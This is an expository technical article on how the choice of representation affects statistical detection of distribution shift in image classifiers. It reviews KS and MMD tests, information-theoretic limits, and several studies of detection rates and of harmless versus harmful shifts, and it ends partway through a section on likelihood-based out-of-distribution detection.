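# How the choice of representation shapes distribution-shift detection and its response to harmless input changes

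## What a shift detector compares, and what its representation leaves out

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of reference inputs, usually the data used to train or validate a machine-learning model, and the distribution of inputs the deployed model receives. It can occur when a hospital replaces a scanner, or when a model trained on summer camera images is still used in winter. The model's output rarely reveals the shift, because a classifier assigns one of its classes to every input, however strange. Shift detection, a branch of statistics and machine learning, develops methods that compare new inputs with reference inputs and raise an alarm when they differ. These methods mostly work without the correct answers (the labels) for the new inputs because, as Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) point out in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, nobody would need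 the model to predict the labels if they were available.

Most detectors first convert each input into a shorter or more meaningful list of numbers, called a representation, and compare those lists instead of the raw inputs. Even a small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the distance between two such lists is a poor measure of how much the photographs differ in content. A change in the inputs can raise an alarm only if it affects the representation.

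### From an input to an alarm

Let P be the distribution of reference inputs and Q the distribution of new ones. The detector has a sample from each. A representation is a function φ that turns an input x into the numbers φ(x) that the detector compares. These may be raw pixel values, the class probabilities that a classifier outputs, or features, meaning the activations of a layer inside a neural network. Some teams use an encoder, a trained network that only turns inputs into features. A two-sample test then uses the two sets of numbers to compute a statistic and a p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level, often 5%.

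Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, laid out this pipeline for images and compared a range of representations in it. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reproduced their results with an average error of 0.03 to 0.05 in detection accuracy. Current monitors use the same design. The one in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) passes a reference window and a recent window of inputs through the deployed model's feature extractor and compares the resulting features. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) runs one test on the classifier's scores and another on its internal features, since the features can change while the distribution of scores stays the same.

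The detector tests whether φ(P) = φ(Q), where φ(P) is the distribution of φ(x) when x is drawn from P, and φ(Q) is defined likewise. If P = Q, then φ(P) = φ(Q) for every φ, so an alarm is evidence of a real difference in the inputs, false alarms aside. But φ(P) and φ(Q) can also be equal when P and Q differ. Suppose φ converts photographs to grey. A red square and a green square of equal brightness then become the same picture, so a new camera that swaps the two colours changes Q without changing φ(Q). The general property is invariance, which Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, define for a transformation T as φ(Tx) = φ(x). If a shift consists only of applying T to the inputs, a detector that uses an invariant φ cannot detect it.

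Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are trivial to construct, since any map from many numbers to few sends many inputs to the same output. They speculate that these cases may be exceedingly unlikely outside deliberate attacks. That is plausible for exact cancellation, but near-cancellation is the more practical worry. If φ shrinks a change to a tenth of its size, the change is still detectable in principle, but detecting it takes a sample roughly a hundred times as large.

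A two-sample test gives one result for a whole batch. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how unlike the reference data a single input is, for instance by its mean distance to the ten nearest reference inputs in the space of φ. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a software library that evaluates datasets, recommends running both kinds of detector, because a batch can pass its test while containing a few very unusual inputs. A batch can also shift without containing any unusual inputs, as when a clinic's share of patients over 70 rises from 30% to 60%.

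Researchers grade OOD scores by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random shifted input as more unusual than a random reference input. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank shifted inputs as more typical than reference inputs. To compare batches, researchers can train a classifier to tell reference inputs from new ones and compute its AUROC on held-out inputs. In DataEval, a result near 0.5 indicates no drift. Either kind of detector can use only the information that φ keeps.

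### Labels, classes and harm

Shifts can be classified by what changes in the relation between an input x and its correct answer y. In a label-preserving shift, often called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. DataEval's example is a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime pictures and then used in heavy fog, where the correct label for a truck is unchanged. Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs. Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. Semantic shift is the arrival of inputs from classes absent in training, such as an animal species the classifier has no label for.

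None of these categories settles whether the deployed model suffers. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that for the purpose of alarms the dividing line should run between harmful and benign shifts. Let R_S(f) be the risk of model f on the reference distribution, meaning its expected loss, for example its error rate. Let R_T(f) be its risk on the new distribution, and ε a tolerance that the user fixes in advance. A shift is harmful when

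R_T(f) > R_S(f) + ε

and harmless, or benign, otherwise. One of their illustrations has inputs spread evenly over a square, with labels that depend (up to a little noise) on whether a point lies outside a circle around one corner. The inputs then crowd towards that corner. Any two-sample test with enough data will find the change, yet a model that has learned the circle goes on answering well. In another, the share of one class drops from 70% to 30% and a good separating line still separates. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) draws the line in the same place, with the risk averaged over the time since deployment.

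A label-preserving change to an image is not always harmless, as changes in colour show. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) tested a ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Turning the test images grey lowered its accuracy from 73.9% to 62.4%, and rotating their hue also lowered it sharply at certain angles. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when it is turned grey, and *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cites earlier evidence that people lose virtually no accuracy on recoloured images.

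Kihara and colleagues also tested a second network, trained partly to imitate a model that had learned from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. Its accuracy fell from 69.7% to 64.6% on the same grey images. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the same shift is harmful to the ordinary network, which lost 11.5 points, and harmless to the second, which lost 5.1. Harm therefore depends on the model and the tolerance as well as on the shift. A detector whose φ comes from a third network uses no information about the model or the tolerance.

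Colour in these images is close to a nuisance factor, a property of the input that does not determine the correct answer. Colour matters in other tasks, so a team needs to specify what the model is for before treating colour as irrelevant. Lengyel and colleagues point out that a purple-blue tint helps to tell monkshood from snapdragon. They also built a task in which the answer was a digit together with its colour. An ordinary network reached 71.6% accuracy on this task, and the same network reached 24.2% when given grey images.

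Some changes are harmless and expected. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a skin-lesion classifier whose patients differ in age between morning and evening. The model was trained on all ages and handles them well, but every batch of recent patients still differs from the reference set, so a strict test of equality would flag every batch. The users want to detect a faulty camera, not these age differences. Some harmful changes, meanwhile, do not show up in the monitored quantities. In the simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), tests on single features found nothing while a weakened link between one feature and the outcome reduced the classifier's precision.

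### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the maximum mean discrepancy

Two tests recur throughout this field. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test handles one coordinate of φ(x) at a time. For that coordinate, let F_P(z) be the share of reference values that are at most z, and F_Q(z) the same share among the new values. The statistic is the widest vertical gap between the two curves:

Z = sup_z |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|

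A representation with K coordinates needs K such tests, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, that chance is about 81%. The Bonferroni correction fixes this by raising an alarm only if the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K, where α is the overall false-alarm rate. For 32 coordinates and α = 5%, at least one p-value must be below about 0.16%. Rabanser and colleagues chose this correction because it is valid however the coordinates depend on each other, which also makes it conservative.

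Testing coordinates separately also misses the change when two uncorrelated coordinates become strongly correlated but each keeps its own distribution, because every F stays the same and the KS tests compare only F.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all coordinates jointly. It needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is near 1 for points much closer together than the bandwidth σ and near 0 for points much further apart. With X and X′ drawn independently from P, and Y and Y′ from Q,

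MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

The statistic is the average similarity within the reference data, plus the average similarity within the new data, minus twice the average similarity across the two. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel. To find out how large a value chance alone would produce, the detector pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times and recomputes the statistic for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a value at least as large as the observed one.

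For a large class of kernels, called characteristic kernels, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is one example. The choice among these kernels would hardly matter with unlimited data, but *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) notes that with finite samples they yield different test powers. A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Each kernel gives more weight to some differences than to others. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, similarly found that tests built on a different family of distances were each sensitive to different localised differences.

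Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) show clearly how much the choice of representation can affect detection in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*. They trained a neural network φ to maximize the power of a test using a kernel built on its features, and compared it with a test using a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs with a tuned bandwidth. Given 400 real handwritten digits and 400 made by a generative network, the learned kernel detected the difference in 99.6% of trials and the Gaussian kernel in 36.3%. The rates were 74.4% and 31.6% when the task was to distinguish the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from those of CIFAR-10.1, a later set intended to be of the same kind.

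Liu and colleagues trained the kernel on one part of the data and ran the test on the rest, because fitting and testing on the same images could produce false detections from chance patterns in the sample. They also kept a component that works directly on the raw inputs, because a kernel applied only to φ(x) distinguishes every pair of distributions only if φ never maps two different inputs to the same output. More data will compensate if the kernel gives little weight to a difference that φ has kept, but neither more data nor a different kernel on φ(x) can recover a difference that φ has removed.

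### Why less information can mean fewer samples

Information theory has an exact statement of what φ can cost. An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are through the ratio of their densities p and q:

D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[ f( p(x)/q(x) ) ]

Here E_Q is the average over inputs drawn from Q, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation distance. The data-processing inequality says that for any fixed φ

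D_f(φ(P)‖φ(Q)) ≤ D_f(P‖Q)

or, in the words of *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017), that transforming the data "can only reduce the ability to distinguish between two probability distributions". The reason is short. φ lumps together all inputs that share an output, and the density ratio of the lump is an average of the ratios inside it. A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Equality holds when the ratio is constant within each lump, so that φ has thrown away only what was useless for telling P from Q. *On Data-Processing and Majorization Inequalities for f-Divergences with Applications* (2019) supplies bounds on how much a given transformation loses.

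Liu and colleagues' learned features beat raw inputs by a wide margin. This is consistent with the inequality, which guarantees that raw inputs do at least as well only for the best possible test, one designed by somebody who already knows P and Q. A real detector has two finite samples and a general-purpose statistic, and every coordinate that does not change adds noise to that statistic. The MMD is also not an f-divergence, and multiplying all features by ten changes it for a given bandwidth even though no information is lost.

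In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) isolated the effect of unchanging coordinates on test power. They took two Gaussian distributions with unit variance in every direction, moved the mean of one by 1 in a single coordinate, and then added coordinates that were identical in both. The KL divergence stays at 0.5 however many coordinates are added, so the problem gets no harder in the information-theoretic sense. But the power of the MMD test fell as the dimension grew, at every bandwidth they tried. A φ that returned only the coordinate that moved would keep the whole divergence and remove the noise from the other coordinates.

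Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a parallel result for classification. No processing of the input can improve the ideal classifier, but a classifier that has to estimate the centres of two classes from a finite, balanced training set does better, up to a small approximation error, after a suitable projection to fewer dimensions. With the class centres twice the noise level apart and 100 training examples per class, their formula gives an error rate of about 34% in 1,000 dimensions and about 21% after projection to 100. The ideal classifier's error rate is 16% in both cases. The projection keeps the direction that separates the classes, and they show that it can be learned from enough unlabelled examples.

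The last condition is the hard one for shift detection, because the direction that matters is that of a change that has not happened yet. Cobb and Van Looveren describe the resulting trade-off. High-dimensional representations are more likely to preserve the change, but low-dimensional ones make tests more powerful if they preserve it too. They are wary of representations taken from the deployed model, since one should assume that such a φ discards all information that did not help with the original task, including features that become informative only after the shift.

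### Colour and content: an example in numbers

A toy case illustrates the trade-off. Each input consists of a colour c and a content s, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In the new data, the mean of c has moved by 1 and nothing else has changed. The detector computes one number per input for n reference and n new inputs, then runs a two-sided two-sample z-test on these numbers at the 5% level. It raises an alarm when the difference between the two sample means, divided by its standard error, is beyond ±1.96.

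Let δ be the movement of the mean in standard deviations of the chosen number. The expected test statistic is δ√(n/2), and for 80% power it has to reach about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 15.7 / δ²

If φ(x) = c, then δ = 1 and 16 inputs per sample are enough. If φ(x) = s + 0.1c, the mean moves by only 0.1 and the variance is 1.01, so δ² = 0.01/1.01 and the test needs about 1,586 inputs per sample. If φ(x) = s, then δ = 0 and the test raises an alarm 5% of the time at any sample size, as it would with no shift. The KL divergence between old and new data is 0.5 on c, about 0.005 on s + 0.1c and zero on s, consistent with the data-processing inequality.

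| Number computed from each input | 16 inputs per sample | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (colour) | 81% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| s + 0.1c (content with a trace of colour) | 6% | 11% | 60% | over 99% |
| s (content) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

*Probability of an alarm when only the mean of the colour has moved.*

The example also reproduces the advantage over raw inputs. A joint test on the means of both properties (chi-squared, with known variances) needs 20 inputs per sample, while the test on c alone needs 16. If unchanging coordinates are added to bring the total to 3,072, as many as in a small colour photograph, the joint test needs about 400 inputs per sample.

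The middle row of the table is closest to practice. A representation s + 0.1c has a correlation of 0.995 with pure content, and anyone checking it would probably call it insensitive to colour. It behaves that way with 100 inputs, but with 10,000 it raises an alarm almost every time. Because a small leak of a nuisance factor into φ triggers an alarm once batches are large, whether a representation can be said to ignore colour depends on the batch size as much as on the network. Trained encoders do leak. *Learning to Test* (2026) reports that the distribution of its encoder's features within each class moved slightly even under benign shifts. Its test compares the deployment with a stated tolerance instead of requiring equality, so these small movements matter only when the deployment is already close to the limit.

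DataEval uses a blunter remedy for one of its detectors, a z-test on a network's reconstruction error for the new images. It caps the batch size used in the formula at 75, so that large batches don't cause the test to flag trivial differences. A shift must then reach about 0.2 standard deviations to be flagged. Under the same rule, the leak in s + 0.1c, at a tenth of a standard deviation, would give a test statistic of about 0.86 in a very large batch, below the one-sided threshold of 1.64. But the cap sets how far φ must move before the test flags a shift, regardless of how much that shift harms the model. If the deployed model relied on c, the same colour shift of one standard deviation could ruin its predictions without triggering the capped detector on s + 0.1c.

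## Raw pixels against learned features: tests on digits and small photographs

Rabanser and colleagues tested which representation lets a detector find a shift from the fewest new inputs. Their 2019 NeurIPS study uses two collections of small images with ten classes each. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. They altered the test images, took samples of 10 to 10,000, and compared these with unaltered images from the same collection. Because they had made the shifts themselves, they could count how often each detector found them.

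### Eight representations

Raw pixels were the baseline. Four other representations reduced each image to 32 numbers without using its label. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training images vary most and records where an image lies along the first 32. Sparse random projection adds and subtracts random selections of pixels. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The study used two autoencoders, one that had learned to rebuild the training images and one that kept its random starting weights.

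The last three representations come from classifiers. A ResNet-18 trained to recognize the digit or object provides two of them, its softmax outputs (ten class probabilities) and its predicted class. The third comes from another ResNet-18, the domain classifier, which is trained on half of the reference and new images to tell the two sets apart. The detector raises an alarm if this network's accuracy on the other half differs significantly from 50%.

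The idea of testing a classifier's outputs comes from Lipton, Wang and Smola, who introduced it in 2018 as black-box shift detection. It has a guarantee for label shift, provided that the images within each class look as they did before. Let p_y and q_y be the lists of class shares in the old and new data, and p_ŷ and q_ŷ the shares of predicted classes. Let C be the classifier's confusion matrix, whose entry C_ij is the share of class-j images that the classifier assigns to class i. In a label shift C stays the same, so

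q_ŷ − p_ŷ = C (q_y − p_y)

If C is invertible, the left side is zero only when the class shares have not changed. So with enough data, the predicted classes alone suffice to detect any label shift. A blur or a rotation changes C, so the guarantee no longer holds. Rabanser and colleagues still tested the method on such shifts.

### Which representation raised the most alarms

They simulated ten kinds of shift, most of them affecting 10%, 50% or all of the new images, and repeated each setting on five random splits of the data. The first table gives the share of runs in which each detector raised an alarm at the 5% level.

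| Representation | Numbers per image | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 784 or 3,072 | 36% | 54% | 72% | 55% |
| PCA | 32 | 36% | 54% | 63% | 55% |
| Random projection | 32 | 27% | 55% | 68% | 54% |
| Trained autoencoder | 32 | 38% | 55% | 69% | 59% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 32 | 33% | 56% | 77% | 61% |
| Softmax outputs | 10 | 47% | 70% | 79% | 50% |
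| Predicted class | 1 | 22%* | 46%* | 57%* | – |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 21%* | 51%* | 67%* | – |

*Detection rates over all simulated shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The KS columns include the Bonferroni correction. Asterisks mark a chi-squared test for the predicted class and a binomial test for the domain classifier.*

With KS tests, the softmax outputs detected the most shifts at every sample size. At 1,000 images they detected 70% of the shifts, compared with 54% for raw pixels. The other representations did about as well as raw pixels at that size. Gaps of a point or two between them mean little, because they are smaller than the average error of the reproduction in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. Keeping only the predicted class instead of the full probabilities lowers the detection rate by 24 percentage points.

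The ranking changes under MMD, where the untrained autoencoder came first at 61% and the softmax outputs last at 50%. Rabanser and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but it probably comes from how the two statistics treat small changes in probability. A confident classifier gives probabilities very close to 0 or 1. The KS statistic depends only on the order of the values, so it can detect a typical probability rising from 0.0001 to 0.001. Their MMD kernel takes its scale from the median distance between images, which for confident outputs is roughly the distance between two different classes, about 1.4, so a change of 0.001 is negligible. A team that copies the representation from this study but not the test may therefore end up using softmax outputs with MMD, the weakest of the MMD combinations.

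The average also covers very different shifts. In the second table, "image change" means a random combination of rotation, sideways movement and zoom. The small version rotates images by 10 degrees and the large version by 90 degrees. Adversarial examples are images with slight changes that an attacker computes from the network to make it give wrong answers.

| Shift | Softmax outputs with KS | Untrained autoencoder with MMD |
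|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 10% | 7% |
| Medium noise | 23% | 30% |
| Large noise | 87% | 100% |
| Small image change | 70% | 63% |
| Medium image change | 90% | 70% |
| Large image change | 97% | 87% |
| Adversarial examples | 83% | 40% |
| Removal of class 0 | 40% | 30% |
| Medium image change and removal of class 0 | 100% | 87% |
| Only class 0, with medium image change | 100% | 100% |

*Detection rates with 1,000 new images. Each rate comes from about 30 runs, so a gap of ten points is a matter of three runs.*

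The gap is largest for adversarial examples, which change the pixels only slightly but have a large effect on a classifier. They therefore show up in the classifier's outputs but hardly at all in random combinations of pixels. For medium and large noise, the random combinations detect the shift in more runs than the classifier's outputs do, but only a few more.

Black-box shift detection has a guarantee for pure label shifts, such as removing images of class 0. Yet tests on the softmax outputs detected this shift in only 40% of runs, compared with 70% for small image changes. The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and some of these label shifts are tiny. For example, removing 10% of the zeros lowers their share of the images from 10% to about 9.1%. With 10,000 images, the detection rate rose to 70% for the removal of class 0 and 93% for small image changes.

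### Alarms for harmless shifts

The 70% for softmax outputs is the average of the ten rates in their column. Rabanser and colleagues classified some of the ten shifts as harmless and others as harmful, but the average gives both the same weight, so the "best" representation in the study is the one that raises the most alarms. Suppose three of the ten shifts were harmless, and a detector always caught the other seven and raised false alarms on these three only at the permitted 5% rate. It would score about 72%, hardly better than the softmax outputs, although it would be much more useful to a team that wants alarms only for harmful shifts. A conference reviewer of their paper made a related complaint, finding it "a bit odd" that the rates average over MNIST and CIFAR-10.

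Rabanser and colleagues also detected two harmless shifts that had not been simulated by altering images. One was in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. When the reference and new sets both contained images from all angles, the tests correctly found no shift. The researchers then put angles from 0 to 175 degrees in the reference set and angles from 180 to 355 degrees in the new one, so that a classifier trained on one side of each object received the other. The tests clearly found a difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall, so a monitor that took it offline in response would have removed a working model. Presumably most of the objects look similar enough from the front and the back for the network to recognize them.

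The tests also found a shift between MNIST's original training and test sets, which researchers normally treat as samples from one distribution. To see where the shift came from, Rabanser and colleagues looked at the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to the test set, and found that many were sixes. On average, the training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and better centred.

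A KS comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 5% divided by the 784 pixels. The researchers picked out the sixes after seeing the data, which makes the p-value overstate the evidence. This hardly matters here, because multiplying the p-value by ten, for the ten digits they could have picked, still gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. The difference is real, and their own check found that it does not harm the classifier.

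### A check for harm and what it costs

That check reuses the domain classifier, which has already learned to separate reference images from new ones. The classifier ranks the held-out images by how confidently it assigns them to the new set. A person labels the top-ranked images, and the team compares these labels with the deployed model's predictions. If the model makes more mistakes on them than a threshold the team chooses, the team counts the shift as harmful.

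Estimating accuracy this way requires somebody who can label images, and Rabanser and colleagues concede that access to such a person is a strong assumption. They found that a good approximation of the accuracy on new data needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer labels than there are images, or 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. An estimate from only 10 labels is very rough. If the true accuracy on the selected images is 90%, its standard error is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with about 3 for an estimate from 100 labels.

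A more basic problem is that the check measures accuracy on the most unusual images, while harm depends on average accuracy over all images. If a fault ruins 5% of the images and the domain classifier ranks exactly those as the most unusual, the model may fail on every labelled image even though its overall accuracy has dropped by at most five points.

The check can also miss damage. If a new camera tints every picture and blurs a few, the tint is enough to separate old from new, so the blurred pictures, on which the model fails, need not rank at the top. The reviewer of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues asked for a discussion of such failure cases and judged the ideas about harm "too preliminary". The domain classifier also works poorly on small batches, detecting only 21% of the shifts with 100 images. Later methods, such as that of Podkopaev and Ramdas, test the model's risk directly.

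### Concepts in place of class probabilities

Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, used artificial images to show that the classifier outputs that did so well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 can miss some shifts. In their first collection, dSprites, each picture shows a white square, ellipse or heart, and the size, rotation and position vary independently of the shape. They trained a network to name the shape and then changed how often particular sizes or positions occurred. Tests on the predicted classes never detected these shifts, however many images they used. Tests on the softmax outputs detected them only in some cases and only with large samples. PCA and random projection did better on changes of position but failed when the shares of the three shapes changed.

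This bears out Cobb and Van Looveren's warning about representations taken from the deployed model. PCA and random projection, as Wijaya and colleagues point out, are not trained for any particular task, so they can register changes unrelated to the label. Their alternative, Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection, trains a network to predict every annotated property of the image, such as shape, size and horizontal position, and tests each prediction separately. It found shifts in the shape and in the other properties alike. It also ranks the properties by a score, the test statistic t_i of property i as a share of the total:

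score_i = t_i / (t_1 + … + t_k)

When the images were moved sideways and up or down, the two position scores were highest. In a second collection, 3dshapes, which shows coloured objects in a coloured room, the score for floor hue was highest when only the floor hue had shifted.

This is a clear improvement in detection, but the shift it detects is harmless. The ordinary classifier reached 100% accuracy on held-out dSprites images of all sizes and positions. Changing the mix of sizes only changes how often it sees images that it already classifies correctly, so its error can hardly rise. For a team that worries only about errors, it was therefore correct that the classifier's outputs triggered no alarm, and the concept detector's alarm was unnecessary.

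The concept detector's advantage is that it names the property that changed. Someone who learns that only the floor hue has changed can decide that the floor is irrelevant. But this requires annotations of every property in the training data, and the detector can name only the annotated properties. Gaussian noise was not one of them, and the detector reported it as a change in all the properties, especially size and rotation. An engineer who took that report literally would look for a fault that does not exist.

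On 3dshapes, predicted classes detected shifts better than the full probabilities did, the reverse of the result on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The classifier had to distinguish 32 combinations of size and shape, some of them very similar. Wijaya and colleagues attribute the reversal to probabilities near the boundary between similar classes, which make a difference in distribution harder to establish.

### Looking one step before the output

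Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, took a different route to the information that class probabilities lose. They kept the deployed classifier and looked inside it. In a layer with weights W, unit i passes its activation x_i to unit j multiplied by the weight W_ji. The network adds up these products for each j and discards the individual terms. Arnal and colleagues keep all the terms, as a matrix G(x) with entries

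G_ij(x) = W_ji x_i

which they call the activation graph. For each class c they average the graphs of up to 1,000 training images to get a mean graph Ḡ_c, and then describe a new image by its distance from each mean:

MAGDiff_c(x) = ‖G(x) − Ḡ_c‖

The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With ten classes, each image has ten distances, as many as the softmax outputs, so the same KS tests and correction apply to both. A shift that changes the individual terms but barely changes their sums can show up in these distances without changing the class probabilities.

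Across five image collections and three kinds of shift (noise, blur, and geometric changes), the average power with 1,000 images was 80.4% for the activation graphs and 59.2% for the softmax outputs. With 100 images, it was 40.7% and 24.7%. Graphs of layers further from the output had even more power. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the graphs of the last layer had slightly less power than the softmax outputs (44.9% against 46.2%), but those of the third-last layer reached 53.7%. The graphs did not improve detection of label shift, as Arnal and colleagues had expected, because the outputs already summarise the network's information about the class.

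The most striking gap is for blur. With half of the MNIST digits blurred at the fourth of six strengths, detection from 100 images succeeded in 63.1% of trials using activation graphs and in 0.4% using softmax outputs. Part of this gap may come from the KS tests on softmax outputs, which must have been far stricter than necessary, because a detector that used its full allowance of 5% false alarms would react more often than 0.4% by chance. But the gap persists at greater strengths and in larger samples, so strictness is unlikely to explain all of it.

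Blur on MNIST is also one of the cases where Arnal and colleagues report almost no change in the classifier's accuracy. As with the concept detector, the new representation improves detection most on the shifts that least affect the deployed model's accuracy. Arnal and colleagues consider this a merit because such shifts can still be a symptom of wrong assumptions or changed conditions. An early alarm would be useful if a camera's lens were slowly going out of focus, but the same sensitivity is a drawback for a team that must retrain or withdraw its model at every alarm.

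### Aerial photographs through three networks

Simulated blur and missing digits are convenient because the experimenter knows exactly what has changed. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, instead used natural shifts between collections of aerial photographs. They trained three backbones, the networks that turn an image into features, on the RESISC45 collection. Two were ResNets of different depths, and the third was ViT-B/16, a transformer. They took the new images from two other collections, AID and UCMerced, and kept only classes that the old and new collections share.

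These shifts did reduce accuracy, though not equally. On UCMerced, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for ResNet-18, from 98.4% to 88.2% for ResNet-50, and from 98.8% to 91.5% for the transformer. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the shift to UCMerced is harmful for both ResNets and harmless for the transformer. On AID, accuracy fell by between 4.6 and 9.3 points, which is harmless for all three models by that standard.

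Detection used the features just before the final classification layer. With ResNet-18 and UCMerced, scores for single images separated old images from new ones only moderately. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the class averages relative to their usual spread, had an AUROC of 0.773. Scores from the classifier's outputs reached about 0.725. At a true-positive rate of 95%, every method had a false-positive rate of at least 83%.

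Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images were generally more effective, and larger windows helped. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the two curves that the KS test compares, had a consistently high detection rate even with 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance, which compares two distributions through the square roots of their probabilities, needed more images. But the detection rate is measured only on windows of shifted images, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

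Almansour and Tonguz found that the same detector can behave differently when the backbone or the new collection changes, so a window size that works for one model may not work for another. They cannot attribute these differences in behavior to a particular property of the images, because their collections differ in both location and how the pictures were taken.

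## Likelihood computed on pixels: house numbers scored as more typical than photographs

The Mahalanobis scores for aerial photographs relied on a classifier's features and class averages. A generative model can score single images without labels or a classifier. It learns the density p(x) of the reference images, which should be high where such images are common, and a detector flags any new image whose density is low. Christopher Bishop proposed this method in 1994. The model's input is the raw pixels, which keep all the information in the image, but the detector reduces each image to one number, the log-likelihood log p(x).

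Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether likelihood separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained generative models on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs in the same 32-by-32 format. The models assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on.

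### Lower variance, higher likelihood

Most of the figures come from Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers z, and training pushes z towards a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of an image is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of z under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

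Glow needed 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test photographs, 2.389 for house numbers and 0.589 for images of a single colour. Over 3,072 pixel values, the gap between photographs and house numbers is about 3,300 bits, so the density is higher for house numbers by a factor of about 2^3,300.

The whole histogram of house numbers lay towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. Averaging five separately trained models changed almost nothing. The same reversal occurred with a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from those before it, and with a variational autoencoder. It also occurred when Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST and tested it on MNIST digits. But a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

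To find the cause, they first split the likelihood into its two terms. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as one would hope, and the volume term more than made up for it. They then trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and the house numbers still came out ahead. For this version they could approximate the gap with a second-order expansion around the average image, which they took to be the same in both collections:

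E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR[log p(x)] ≈ (1/2σ²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

Here σ² is the variance of the Gaussian, and each α depends on the network's weights. The three numbers are the differences in pixel variance between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the three colour channels, summed over the image. CIFAR-10 has higher variance in every channel, so SVHN gets the higher likelihood whatever the weights are.

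A single Gaussian behaves the same way. If the model is a standard normal distribution and the data have the same mean but variance v, their average log-density is −½ log 2π − v/2. Reducing v from 1 to 0.5 raises the average log-density by 0.25 per coordinate, or 768 over 3,072 coordinates.

If the explanation is right, pulling all pixel values towards middle grey should raise the likelihood of both collections, and Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed that it does. This change reduces contrast but leaves the labels unchanged unless it is extreme. A detector that flags low likelihood would therefore tend to rate washed-out photographs from a failing camera as more typical than good ones. The derivation covers only flows with a constant volume term, and for the other models the explanation is plausible but unproven.

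### Background pixels and likelihood ratios

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked at where in the image the likelihood comes from. Their model, PixelCNN++, computes it as a sum with one term per pixel:

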